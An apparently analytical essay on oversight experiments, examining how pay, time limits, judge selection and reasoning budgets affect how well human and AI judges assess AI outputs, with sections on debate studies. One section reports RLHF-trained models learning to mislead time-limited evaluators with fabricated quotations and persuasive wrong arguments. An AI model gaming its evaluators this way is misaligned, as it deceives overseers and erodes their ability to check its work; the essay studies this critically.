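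Their second study contains a better test of pay, though they didn't design it as one. In it, 106 freelancers read an AI's answer to each of 48 questions and then researched it online. The first wave of 67 people earned a flat $17.50 per question. The researchers thought the incentives and instructions had been inadequate, so they offered the second wave of 39 people a further $15 for each correct answer on 45 of the questions. Participants who got no further help from the AI averaged 74% accuracy in both waves. Each person answered so many questions that averages varied little from person to person, so the margin of error on this comparison is only about 3 points, much smaller than in the DeepMind experiment. Participants who also received AI-written suggestions for what to research averaged 72% in the first wave and 75% in the second, a difference that could be chance.

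The comparison is limited because participants were not assigned to the waves at random and the instructions changed along with the pay. The second wave also had explicit permission to spend more than 20 minutes on a question, but few people did, so the bonus may not have increased effort much.

The bonus helps to explain why: it could reach $675 in total, but it offered very little for the extra work it was meant to encourage. As in the first study, always agreeing with the AI would have scored 75%, so perfect checking could add at most a quarter of the $15 bonus for each question, or $3.75 on average. A judge who spent another 20 minutes on a question and raised the chance of a correct answer by five percentage points would earn an average of 75 cents more.

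### A small bonus that worked

Jain and colleagues expected pay to reduce over-reliance because Vasconcelos et al. had found that it did. Participants in that earlier experiment saw a maze with four exits and an AI's suggestion of the correct one. The researchers simulated the AI, so they could control when it was wrong. To test the effect of pay, they recruited 114 people and used their hardest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares. Half the participants saw only the suggested exit. The others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, which passed through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

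Every participant earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct maze paid 50 cents, with an estimated difference of 0.93 (95% credible interval 0.41 to 1.46). If these numbers are log-odds, as the size of some other estimates in the paper implies, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about two and a half times as high at 1 cent as at 50 cents.

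Highlighting the route had a much larger effect than pay, with an estimated difference of 2.47 on the same scale. Checking a highlighted route means following a line and looking for a wall, which is far less work than solving the maze. In an earlier test with 15 people, the researchers made errors even more obvious by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Anyone with enough patience can find the error in a maze, so the participants who had accepted wrong suggestions on similar mazes evidently did so because checking took too much patience, not because they had reached a limit on what they could verify.

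The pay result has several limitations. Each participant saw only about two wrong suggestions at each rate of pay. Everyone also experienced both rates, so the contrast may have mattered as much as the money. People may have made less effort for 1 cent because they knew that other mazes were worth 50. A group paid a flat fee would have helped to separate these possibilities. Lower over-reliance also doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy, because a participant who grew suspicious and rejected more of the AI's suggestions at random would accept fewer wrong ones but also fewer right ones.

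Jain and colleagues say their result differs from this earlier work, but the two studies measure over-reliance differently. Vasconcelos et al. count how often people accept a wrong suggestion, while Jain and colleagues compare judges who have AI help with judges who don't. The results still differ, since the judges in the fact-checking study who saw wrong reasoning did no better with a bonus.

### Deepfakes and a month's income

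Two experiments outside AI oversight tried to separate low motivation from low ability. In *Fooled twice*, Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra (2021) tested whether people can spot deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos made with AI. Each of the 210 participants watched 16 videos, half of them fake. Neither raising awareness of deepfakes nor paying for accuracy improved detection. The researchers concluded that people can't reliably detect deepfakes but think they can.

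Money would have helped if viewers had simply been careless, so the result suggests that they lacked the ability. The strength of that evidence depends on how small an improvement the experiment could detect. According to a calculation in the paper's supplement, Köbis and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of *f* = 0.216 among their three groups. If one group did better than the other two, this is a gap of about 0.46 standard deviations. Luck alone gives individual scores on 16 videos a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, so the experiment could reliably detect an improvement of about 6 points or more, much like the DeepMind study, but could have missed smaller gains.

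The overconfidence makes the result harder to interpret, because some viewers who were wrongly sure a video was real might have found the flaws if they had looked harder.

Difficulty also depends on the videos. *Is this real?*, a later paper on deepfakes, reports that average human accuracy on fake videos has ranged from 58% to 89% across several studies, including this one. Finding no effect of pay on one set of videos therefore can't establish how well people can judge another set.

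The experiment by Enke and colleagues in Nairobi leaves less doubt about whether the money mattered, because the students took clearly longer to respond when the stakes were very high. The experiment compared no pay, the usual amount for a laboratory experiment, and more than a month's income. It tested four well-known mistakes: neglecting base rates, anchoring (letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate toward it), failing to think through what would follow in each possible case, and relying on a quick intuitive answer that is wrong. Very high stakes didn't come close to eliminating any of them.

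The improvements were small and uneven. Enke and colleagues report that the largest came from people relying less on their intuitions. A second look can correct a wrong first impression if the person knows how to work out the right answer, but someone who has never learned to use base rates can spend hours on a problem and still leave them out. Few judges of AI outputs will ever have a month's income at stake, so if the same pattern holds for judging, a developer can't expect pay to fix errors like this.

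### When pay changes effort, and when effort changes accuracy

The size of the bonus explains little about these results. In the maze experiment, the AI was right on about three mazes in four, so at 50 cents a maze, perfect checking earned only about 12 cents more per maze than always agreeing. People still became less likely to accept wrong suggestions. For Recchia and colleagues' freelancers, perfect checking was worth about 30 times as much per question, but accuracy barely changed.

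Tasks differ in how much a minute of work achieves. Someone tracing a path through a maze makes visible progress and knows when they have finished, but a freelancer comparing two Lojban sentences can read about the grammar for 20 minutes without knowing whether the next page will settle the question. Even if the payment for a correct answer is generous, the freelancer can't be sure that more checking will help them earn it.

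An experimenter can strengthen the incentive to check, without spending more on bonuses, by using an AI that is wrong more often. If the AI in the freelancers' study had been right on only half the questions, always agreeing would have earned an average of $7.50 per question and perfect checking would still have earned $15, so the reward for checking would have doubled from $3.75 to $7.50. But this makes the experiment less realistic, because people usually consult AI systems that are right more than half the time, and judges who know the AI is often wrong will be more suspicious of it.

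Extra effort improves accuracy when judges have a method that works and haven't finished applying it, as when they trace the maze or reconsider a hasty intuition. It probably helps with only some fact-checking. Some false sentences are easy to disprove once a judge opens the right web page, so a longer search will catch more of them. Others depend on how to interpret a source the judge has already read, so another ten minutes of searching may add nothing.

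This suggests varying pay and the ease of checking in the same experiment. Judges assessing an AI's claim about a contract could work with or without a bonus, and with or without the relevant clause displayed beside the claim. If the bonus raised accuracy only when the clause was displayed, the judges were willing to check but had trouble finding the clause. If they did badly in all four groups, even though the bonus made them work longer, the next step would be to test whether they understood the clause.

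## Lifting the time limit

A bonus can't make judges work past the time limit. If the limit cuts most judges off before they would have stopped, it hides how hard they were willing to work. Under a three-minute limit, a judge who would have given up after four minutes and one who would have continued for forty both record three minutes. The limit also hides how well they could have done, because the experimenter sees only the beginning of each judge's accuracy curve. This is why the slow judges and the stuck judges looked alike at three minutes, although their accuracy ceilings were 95% and 62%.

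An experimenter can measure how a deadline affects judges' accuracy by giving the same questions to similar judges without one. A team at New York University did this while trying to write difficult reading questions. Wen and colleagues later used those questions, with a deadline, to test whether people can judge an AI's answers.

### The same readers with and without a clock

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) contains 6,737 four-option multiple-choice questions about long passages, mostly science fiction stories and magazine articles, that average 5,159 tokens. The researchers wanted questions that nobody could answer by skimming, so they tested every question on readers with a strict time limit and on readers with none.

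All the readers came from one pool of 45 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They had passed a reading test that about 70% of applicants failed, and they could take part in both versions.

| | Timed | Untimed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the passage appears | Read one question and its options, with no limit | Nothing |
| Time with the passage | 40 seconds, then 5 more to answer | No limit; about 50–60 minutes for 20 questions |
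| Bonus per correct answer | $0.20 | $0.50 |
| Accuracy of individual readers | 48.2% | 91.2% |

The timed readers' score mainly reflects a lack of time, not low effort or a lack of skill. One question in ten was a catch question, the researchers' name for a question with a known answer. It might ask who spoke a certain line, which a reader could find in seconds with a text search. Readers got 83.8% of the catch questions right, so most of them were searching in earnest. The timed readers also came from the same pool as the untimed ones, so they didn't lack skill.

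The comparison has some flaws. Untimed readers could earn more per question, and thinking about one question may have helped them with the other 19. The gold label was the majority answer of the untimed readers and the question's writer, so each untimed reader was scored against an answer they had voted on. Pang and colleagues also discarded the work of readers who fell below 75% in a round. In a separate check, they gave 367 of the questions to new readers whose answers didn't affect the gold labels, and the majority answer of three such readers was right 93.5% of the time. A majority is usually more accurate than an individual, but these flaws still can't account for much of the 43-point gap.

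About half of the questions are in a subset called HARD, which most of the timed readers got wrong. In the separate check, the new readers' majority answer was right on 89.1% of the HARD questions they saw. Someone who ran only the timed test might have concluded that people can't answer these questions.

Even with the time limit, the score rose from 39.5% in the first round of data collection to 58.4% in the last, although the question writers earned bonuses for questions the timed readers got wrong. Pang and colleagues think the readers had found better ways to search.

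### Three minutes for a long passage

QuALITY has since become a common source of questions for debate experiments, which usually hide the passage from the judge. Wen and colleagues let judges see the passage but gave them only three minutes with it.

They cut each question down to two options, the correct answer and the wrong option with the most votes. This made skimming less useful. The timed QuALITY readers scored 48.2%, about what someone would get by ruling out two weak options and guessing between the other two. A judge with the same skill would have to guess on the two-option questions, because the weak options are already gone.

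A small language model, Llama-2-7B, chose one of the two answers and wrote an argument for it. The judge then decided which answer was right. In a programming task, judges had ten minutes to decide whether a model's Python program solved a problem, and they could write and run their own tests. For each task, the researchers sampled 250 questions and collected verdicts on the model's outputs from before and after RLHF. Judges didn't know which version they were judging.

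The researchers hired 45 freelancers for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They kept the 35 who did well enough in a trial and dropped those who blindly agreed with the model. For the programming task, they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and kept ten.

The pay was also good. A correct verdict on the reading task earned $3 and a wrong one $1.50. The model was right about half the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would have earned about $2.25 per question, 75 cents less than a perfect judge. At 20 questions an hour, that is $45 instead of $60. Programmers could earn $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence, against $1 for a wrong one. Because the judges were screened and had this much money at stake, plain indifference is unlikely to explain the errors.

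| Task, and what the model trained against | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF | Share of all verdicts that were wrong, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading: predictor of verdicts on this task | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading: predictor of general chatbot preferences | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming: the two simplest tests for each problem | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

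The researchers emphasise the increases, but the readers were already wrong on more than 40% of the questions before any RLHF. Guessing would have made them wrong on 50%.

A QuALITY passage of average length has roughly 3,900 words and takes about 16 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, an ordinary pace for an adult. In three minutes, a judge can read about 750 words, or a fifth of the passage, with no time left for the question or the model's argument. To finish the passage, they would have to read 1,300 words a minute. Wen and colleagues took the three-minute limit from earlier studies and call their limits "decent yet not redundant", but three minutes seems too short for the reading task.

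### What the effort check could detect

Wen and colleagues considered whether judges had tried less hard on the trained models' outputs. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF. Programmers had up to 600 seconds per program and spent an average of 558 on the trained model's programs and 540 on the original's. They also wrote slightly more tests, and more varied ones, for the trained model's programs. The researchers concluded that judges had put in similar or greater effort after RLHF but had still done worse.

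The reading times can't support this conclusion because they reached the three-minute limit in both conditions, which could hide a difference between them. Suppose the judges wanted five minutes for each of the original model's answers and 15 for each of the trained model's. The recorded time would be three minutes for both. It would also be three minutes for a judge who skimmed for one minute and stared at the screen for two.

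The programming times are only slightly more informative, because averages this close to the limit suggest that many judges ran out of time. If 70% of the verdicts on the original model's programs took the full ten minutes and the rest averaged 400 seconds, the overall average would be 540 seconds. If 80% of the verdicts on the trained model's programs took the full ten minutes and the rest averaged 390 seconds, the overall average would be 558 seconds. The difference in how long judges wanted could therefore be much larger, even though the recorded gap is only 18 seconds.

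The number and variety of tests are better measures of effort than time spent, since they show what judges did with that time. Together, the tests and times make it unlikely that the programmers slacked off on the trained model's programs. But this only compares effort before and after RLHF. Judges can work equally hard on both sets of programs and still perform far below what they could achieve on either.

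The programmers' tests suggest that they were. In a pilot study, judges wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. One faulty program from the trained model passed all four tests that a judge wrote for it, but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. A test picked at random from the benchmark would have exposed the fault about three times in four, so it wasn't well hidden. The judge needed different tests more than extra ones, and another hour might have helped only if the judge had spent it on harder inputs.

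Some judges may also have missed a check they had time for. The models often fabricated evidence, and judges found the trained model's fabrications more convincing. If a model invents a quotation, a text search will show within seconds that it isn't in the passage. QuALITY's timed readers did that kind of search successfully in 45 seconds. Searching doesn't expose a real quotation taken out of context, which the models also used, because the judge has to understand the surrounding story.

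### Slower to check, or impossible to check

In the abstract published at ICLR, a machine learning conference, Wen and colleagues describe the judges as "time-constrained". They are less careful in the main text, where one finding is headed "RLHF weakens humans' ability to evaluate". If ability means what a judge can achieve with full effort and enough time, the experiment didn't measure it.

It did measure judges' errors under a deadline, and that evidence is fairly strong. The judges didn't know which model they were judging, and the time limit was the same for both models. The increase in errors was widespread, with error rates rising for 71% of the readers in one reading experiment, 76% in the other, and nine of the ten programmers. So these models' outputs became harder to judge for people with three minutes to read or ten minutes to test a program.

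The outputs weren't necessarily hard to verify. On the reading task, the gold labels came from QuALITY's untimed readers, so the experiment depends on the assumption that people with enough time can find the right answer. However, those readers didn't have an AI arguing for the wrong answer, and might have done worse if they had.

Under a deadline, the accuracy formula can give the same score whether arguments take longer to check or the judges' ceiling is lower. Suppose the slow judges, with a ceiling of 95% and a checking speed *k* of 0.1, assess an untrained model. At three minutes they score 61.7%. If training makes the model's arguments take twice as long to check, *k* falls to 0.05 and the three-minute score falls to 56.3%. The score would fall by the same amount if *k* stayed at 0.1 and the ceiling dropped to about 74%. With an hour per question, judges would reach 93% if the arguments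 had only become slower to check, but 74% if the ceiling had dropped.

Lack of time probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Judges who guess because they ran out of time should get about half of their verdicts wrong, but the readers got 58.5% wrong for one of the trained models. The arguments seem to have pulled them toward wrong answers, and more time might not undo this. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers grew more confident in an AI's wrong answers after 20 minutes of their own research, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, skilled non-experts stayed inaccurate even with ample time. Unlike those people, though, QuALITY judges have a text that contains the answer.

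Testing this would take little extra time per question. QuALITY has about 18 questions per passage, so a judge could read a passage once, without a limit, and then assess the model's answers to all 18. A 16-minute reading would add less than a minute to each verdict. This is how the untimed QuALITY readers averaged only about three minutes per question, the same time that Wen and colleagues allowed. But Wen and colleagues assigned questions to judges at random, so their judges probably faced a new passage almost every time. If judges who had read the passage accepted the trained model's wrong answers no more often than the original model's, RLHF would have made the answers slower to check but still checkable. A large remaining gap would be much better evidence that the arguments can mislead a well-informed reader.

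For the programs, the equivalent would be an hour per program and a short lesson on writing tests with large or unusual inputs. Some judges should get the extra time without the lesson, to show which of the two helped.

### The dispute over the training

In a later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and concluded that major bugs may have caused much of the models' misleading behavior.

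In the reading task, the training code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and it classified 86% to 88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to settle the question. The predictor that scored the answers wasn't given the passage. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could raise its reward only by making its answers more convincing.

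This helps explain how training on unhurried verdicts could produce such a misleading model, since a predictor without access to the passage can't learn what made an answer correct. The evaluators who gave those verdicts hadn't seen the whole passage either, according to the original paper's first author.

The critics then reran the reading experiment with the general chatbot predictor. They gave the model and the predictor the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept their other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. So the newer model or the new instructions must also account for part of the difference between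 the experiments.

The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code cut off the end of roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and the limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or retrain the model against the predictor of verdicts on the reading task, the training that had raised false positives from 41.0% to 65.1%.

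The original team replied that the flaws in the reward were deliberate. They wanted to see what a model learns from flawed supervision, and they had never prompted it to deceive people or directly rewarded it for doing so. They argued that developers often shorten inputs to save computing power. They also said that hiding the passage from the predictor was realistic, since people with limited time can't check a long article for every answer.

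This may be a fair picture of hurried labelling, but the study builds a shortage of time into both the training, where the predictor stands in for people who never open the article, and the test, where judges have three minutes. Nobody had enough time to read the passage, so the experiment can't show what a developer would get by paying people to read it.

Whatever caused the model to write those wrong answers, judges accepted 65.1% of them in three minutes. But if the critique is right, ordinary RLHF would produce fewer answers like these, so the experiment is weaker evidence about what reviewers at an AI company will face.

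### Judges whose effort the experimenter can set

Lifting the limit is easier when the judge is an AI model. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can control the length of that reasoning with an effort setting or a token cap. An experimenter can run one judge on the same items with different amounts of reasoning, without the boredom or memory of earlier runs that could affect a human judge.

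Raising a model's token budget doesn't necessarily make it reason more. In *TimeStampEval* (2025), which tested a model on finding text in long transcripts, the model typically used 600 to 850 tokens of reasoning whether its budget was 1,000 tokens or 20,000. Equal accuracy at those two budgets therefore wouldn't show whether more reasoning helps. The number of tokens used is the natural manipulation check for a model judge.

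On problem solving, the curve can look much like the one for human judges. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) describes accuracy as a function of the reasoning budget *b*:

*A*(*b*) = *A*<sub>max</sub>(1 − e<sup>−*b*/τ</sup>) + ε(*b*)

Here *A*<sub>max</sub> is the accuracy ceiling, and τ, about 1,000 tokens, sets how quickly accuracy approaches it. ε(*b*) allows for errors that build up during long reasoning. Past a budget of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, models often got worse because they replaced correct steps with plausible wrong ones. However, the problems were easy, and GPT-5 scored 97% at both medium and high effort, which left little room for improvement.

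Judging is a different task, and the results vary. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) found that extra computation improved evaluation on mathematics and code, domains chosen partly because they are easy to verify. Three other studies compare the same judge at different settings on harder material.

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had models check 1,860 steps from AI solutions to recent olympiad-level mathematics problems. Specialists had already spent more than 500 hours labelling the steps. A judge's score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on incorrect steps, so a judge that accepts everything gets zero. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave models a correct solution for reference and measured how often they agreed with human experts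 on whether a whole proof should pass. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested whether models notice omissions in AI-written clinical notes.

| Study | Judge | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandit and colleagues | gpt-oss-20B | 59.7 | 70.9 |
| Pandit and colleagues | gpt-oss-120B | 61.5 | 74.6 |
| Grayzel | gpt-oss-120B | 72% | 84% |
| Grayzel | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 84% |
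| *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* | Prompt found by a search | 0.546 | 0.669 |
| *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* | Best hand-written prompt | 0.635 | 0.648 |

OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models improved a lot with more reasoning. Experts failed about 70% of the proofs in Grayzel's sample, so a judge that failed every proof would have agreed with them about 70% of the time. With little reasoning, gpt-oss-120B did barely better than that. A researcher who tested it only at that setting might have concluded that it couldn't grade proofs at all. Pandit and colleagues also tried taking a vote across several runs of a judge, which didn't produce similar gains. If the same is true of people, adding more judges with three minutes each won't replace one judge with half an hour.

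Grayzel calls reasoning effort "a model-specific lever". Gemini 3.1 Pro did equally well at its default and high settings, although the high setting cost four times as much. It may already have been near the best it could do. With 200 proofs, each score has a margin of error of about five points, so the test could have missed a small gain.

The clinical notes case shows how a low budget can distort a judge's development as well as its score. The researchers had searched for better prompts with the judge's reasoning switched off, so the search could reject a useful instruction because the judge had no room to carry it out. When they reran the winning prompt unchanged with a generous budget, its score rose by 0.123 (95% interval 0.059 to 0.189). The hand-written prompt gained only 0.013 (95% interval −0.047 to 0.071). Good instructions seem to have substituted for some of the reasoning the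 judge would otherwise have needed.

A stronger model may also have less to gain from reasoning. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) switched reasoning on and off in Qwen3 models of three sizes, and found that the larger models had less room to improve because they already judged better than the smaller ones with reasoning off.

More reasoning sometimes makes a judge less accurate. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) had models assess AI agents that operate a computer. When judging whether an agent's intermediate goals were achievable, two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models generally did worse at higher effort, apparently because they became too optimistic. Some models also did better with no reasoning than with a little, perhaps because a small budget cuts the reasoning off partway. Accuracy at a low setting can therefore be higher or lower than accuracy at other settings, so a researcher needs to test several to see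 how accuracy changes with effort.

When a model's accuracy levels off, the limit is specific to that model and its instructions. On the olympiad steps, gpt-oss-120B reached 74.6 with longer reasoning, but GPT-5 scored 85.8 on the same steps. Many of the weaker models accepted nearly every step, including the wrong ones, though a better judge could find the mistakes they missed.

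## Trained and selected judges in debate experiments

An experimenter can also choose better judges or train the ones they have, and debate researchers have often done so. In 2022, a group at New York University (NYU) reported two experiments in which debate didn't help people answer questions. In experiments published in 2023 and 2024, with more experienced or better-trained judges, debate did help. Better judges may not explain the difference, because the later experiments also changed the debaters, the rules and what judges could see, and one of the early experiments had already used selected judges with good pay and ample time.

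All four experiments used questions from QuALITY, a collection of questions about long passages, and gave judges two options, the correct answer and a tempting wrong one.

### Two experiments in which arguments didn't help

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced freelance writers to read the passages and argue for one of the two answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations. Judges then had 90 seconds with the passage, the quotations for both answers and both arguments. In one comparison condition, judges saw the passage and quotations without the arguments, and in the other they saw only the passage.

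The 194 judges came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and had scored above 90% on a reading test that about 40% of applicants failed. They earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for each correct verdict. About one question in ten was a known-answer item. In the conditions with quotations, for example, the researchers paired the wrong option with material about a different question. The median judge got 88.9% of these items right, so most judges were making some effort.

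Accuracy was 63–70% with the passage alone, 72–74% with quotations added, and 68–72% with both quotations and arguments, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong option. Quotations helped, but adding arguments to them did not. The published data cover 1,472 questions with three judges each, or about 4,400 verdicts per condition, which is enough to take this result seriously. If the verdicts are independent, the margin of error on a difference between conditions is about two points.

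But the judges can't have given the arguments much thought. The median judge in the full condition answered after 57 seconds. When the same team later ran a pilot without a time limit, good judges spent a median of 73 seconds on the opening material alone, before they saw the passage.

The pay gave judges a reason to hurry. At 65% accuracy, judges earned an average of 41 cents per question. A judge who spent a minute on each question and could go straight to the next would give up about 20 cents by spending another 30 seconds on one. Even if the extra time guaranteed a correct answer, it would add only 14 cents to the expected bonus.

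Parrish and colleagues had tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds with an earlier group of judges and found virtually no difference in accuracy. They inferred that time probably wasn't the main obstacle. But raising the limit has little effect on judges who finish before reaching it, and these judges had little financial reason to use the extra time.

The follow-up experiment fixed most of these problems. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, received 144 applications from freelancers, hired 32 as judges, and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. They used these judges' pilot times to set a limit of five minutes per judgment, which was enough for the slower judges and longer questions. Wen and colleagues did not base their three-minute reading limit on how long their judges needed.

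The bonus now depended on confidence. A judge gained 60 cents for a fully confident correct answer, lost 60 cents for a fully confident wrong one, and gained 15 cents for abstaining. Over 200 judgments, a judge who always abstained would earn $30, and one who was always fully confident and right 75% of the time would earn $60. Writers also added a round of rebuttals, so judges gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the rebuttals.

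Without arguments, judges were right 74.8% of the time and abstained 8.0% of the time. With opening arguments, those figures were 72.8% and 6.8%. If each abstention counts as a coin toss, the scores are 79% and 76%, and the scores after the rebuttals were almost the same. The selected judges therefore did five or six points better than the Mechanical Turk workers, but arguments still didn't help them.

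The researchers then changed the bonus so that judges gained by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure. Judges responded mainly by abstaining more often, 20–26% of the time, and accuracy on the remaining answers rose only slightly, from 78–81% to 82–83%.

This second experiment was much smaller. Its statistical test appears to include only 13 judges, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Even so, low effort is a poor explanation for its result, because the researchers had improved on the first experiment's judge selection, pay and time.

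### Debates about a text the judge can't read

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people who took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on NYU's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. Judges could not read the passage. They saw the debaters' arguments and short quotations that the software had checked against the text, and they could question both sides for as many rounds as they liked.

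Judges earned an hourly wage whatever their score, but a leaderboard ranked them by this formula:

*S* = log<sub>2</sub>(*p*) − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the probability the judge assigned to the correct answer at the end, and *t* is how many times the judge chose to continue. A judge who assigned 50% to the correct answer scored −1 before the penalty, and one who assigned 80% scored −0.32. The penalty for another round was mild. A judge who was 80% sure, and whose confidence matched their accuracy, would gain from another round if they expected it to raise their accuracy by more than about 2.5 percentage points. Judges learned the correct answer after each debate, so they could learn from their mistakes.

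Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), but its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 21 percentage points. That range is too narrow, because it treats the sessions as independent when they involved only 19 people and many shared a story or a question. The researchers also introduced consultancy about four months after they began collecting debates, and the mix of participants changed over time. Judges may have had more practice by the time they saw consultancies, which would have made debate look less helpful than it was. The small samples are a good reason to doubt the size of the benefit, although a later experiment found a similar one.

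That experiment, reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), used AI debaters and human judges. The judges were professional annotators from Pareto, a platform that recruits through referrals, and earned about $35 an hour. After a training phase, the researchers kept 21 of the 30, choosing those who agreed with the other annotators and explained their verdicts well. They did not select judges by how often they matched the gold labels, because nobody would have such labels for questions beyond human knowledge.

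The judges then spent five weeks on trial experiments and had four weeks to complete a final test of 47 questions. The debaters were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a scoring model picked the most persuasive. Each debate had three rounds and at most 900 words. Khan and colleagues report more than a thousand hours of judging and 6,476 judgments over the whole project. This suggests about nine minutes per judgment, compared with less than four minutes to read 900 words at an ordinary pace.

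Judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. On a separate set of 24 questions, judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. The 28-point gap between these judges and those who saw a debate includes the benefit of seeing any evidence from the story at all. The 10-point gap between consultancy and debate is a better measure of what the second debater adds, and it matches the gap Michael and colleagues found.

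### What changed between the null and positive results

| | Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 194 screened crowd workers | Best 16 of 32 freelancers | 19 people, mostly college debaters | 21 of 30 trained annotators |
| Pay | Small fee, 40-cent bonus for a correct verdict | Bonus or penalty of up to 60 cents | Hourly, plus a leaderboard | About $35 an hour |
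| Time | 90 seconds | 5 minutes per judgment | Judge decides when to stop | About 9 minutes on average |
| Could judges read the passage? | Yes, within the limit | Yes, within the limit | No | No |
| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Skilled human debaters | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Rounds | 1 | 2 | 2.7 on average | 3 |
| Could judges ask questions? | No | No | Yes | In one version |
| Comparison condition | Passage and both sides' quotations | Passage and both sides' quotations | Consultancy | Consultancy |
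| Accuracy with debate | 68–72% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| Accuracy in comparison condition | 72–74% | 79% | 74% | 78% |

The percentages for the two-turn experiment count abstentions as coin tosses. The experiments also differed in how their questions were chosen. Michael et al. and Khan et al. used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, and Khan et al. also dropped any that a reader had found ambiguous. This filtering could raise accuracy even if the judges were no better.

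The experiments differ in so many ways that the higher scores in the last two columns can't show how much of the improvement came from better judges. There is some evidence against two of the other explanations, though. Michael and colleagues suggest that longer debates and the chance to ask questions helped their judges, but Khan and colleagues found identical accuracy in debates with and without questions from the judge. They varied the number of rounds only for AI judges, which did best after one or two. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also found that judges were equally accurate on one-turn and two-turn debates. Extra rounds could still help human judges, but they seem unlikely to account for the change from no benefit to ten points.

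The comparison condition is a more likely explanation. In both experiments by Parrish and colleagues, judges in the comparison condition had the passage and quotations selected by writers on each side, so they were already getting much of what debate offers. In a consultancy, all the evidence comes from one expert, who may be hiding the part that matters. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opposing debater can supply that evidence.

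The choice of comparison affects whether the first experiment counts as a null result. Judges who had the arguments and quotations did one to five points better than judges who had the passage alone, so someone who considers the quotations part of the debate could fairly say that debate helped a little.

Khan and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The researchers gave an AI judge quotations alone, arguments alone, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone, because the debaters' own words made it easier to defend the wrong answer. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

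The two-turn paper concludes that for reading comprehension questions "debate is not a helpful format". But it tested a narrower question, whether written arguments help people who can already see the evidence from both sides and look up the rest. Its judges did fairly well under those conditions, so the paper is also only weak evidence of a verification limit.

### Mistakes that more attention would have prevented

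Good judges still make mistakes. Michael and colleagues read every debate that ended in a wrong verdict and recorded what went wrong. Their percentages imply that there were 24 such debates. The judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater in nine of them and stopped too soon in eight, either after a single round or immediately after switching sides.

If judges had caught all nine of those clear arguments and then reached the right verdict each time, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%. The researchers estimate that the best achievable score was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had doubtful gold labels. So even in this small group of skilled judges, inattention could account for most of the gap between actual and achievable accuracy. Its true share is probably smaller, since a debate could have several faults at once. In 11 of the 24 debates,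 the honest debater had also failed to make good use of the evidence, which a more attentive judge could not have fully corrected.

Judges also differed in accuracy. The better half were right in at least 90% of their debates, and the top two judged 18 debates each and were right in all of them. An experimenter who hired only people like the top two may gain less than those records suggest. A judge whose true accuracy was 84% would have about a 4% chance of getting all 18 debates right, so one perfect record among 19 judges would not be surprising.

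Pooling verdicts can reduce individual mistakes. Khan and colleagues combined the verdicts of up to six judges on a question, giving more weight to confident ones, and accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Pooling would have done little if the 12% of wrong verdicts had come from questions that nobody could settle. Different judges must have failed on different questions, or seen different debates about the same question, with the honest side arguing better in some than in others. Khan and colleagues leave open which of these mattered more. Jain and colleagues took the most common verdict on each sentence from the fact-checkers they recruited, which raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%.

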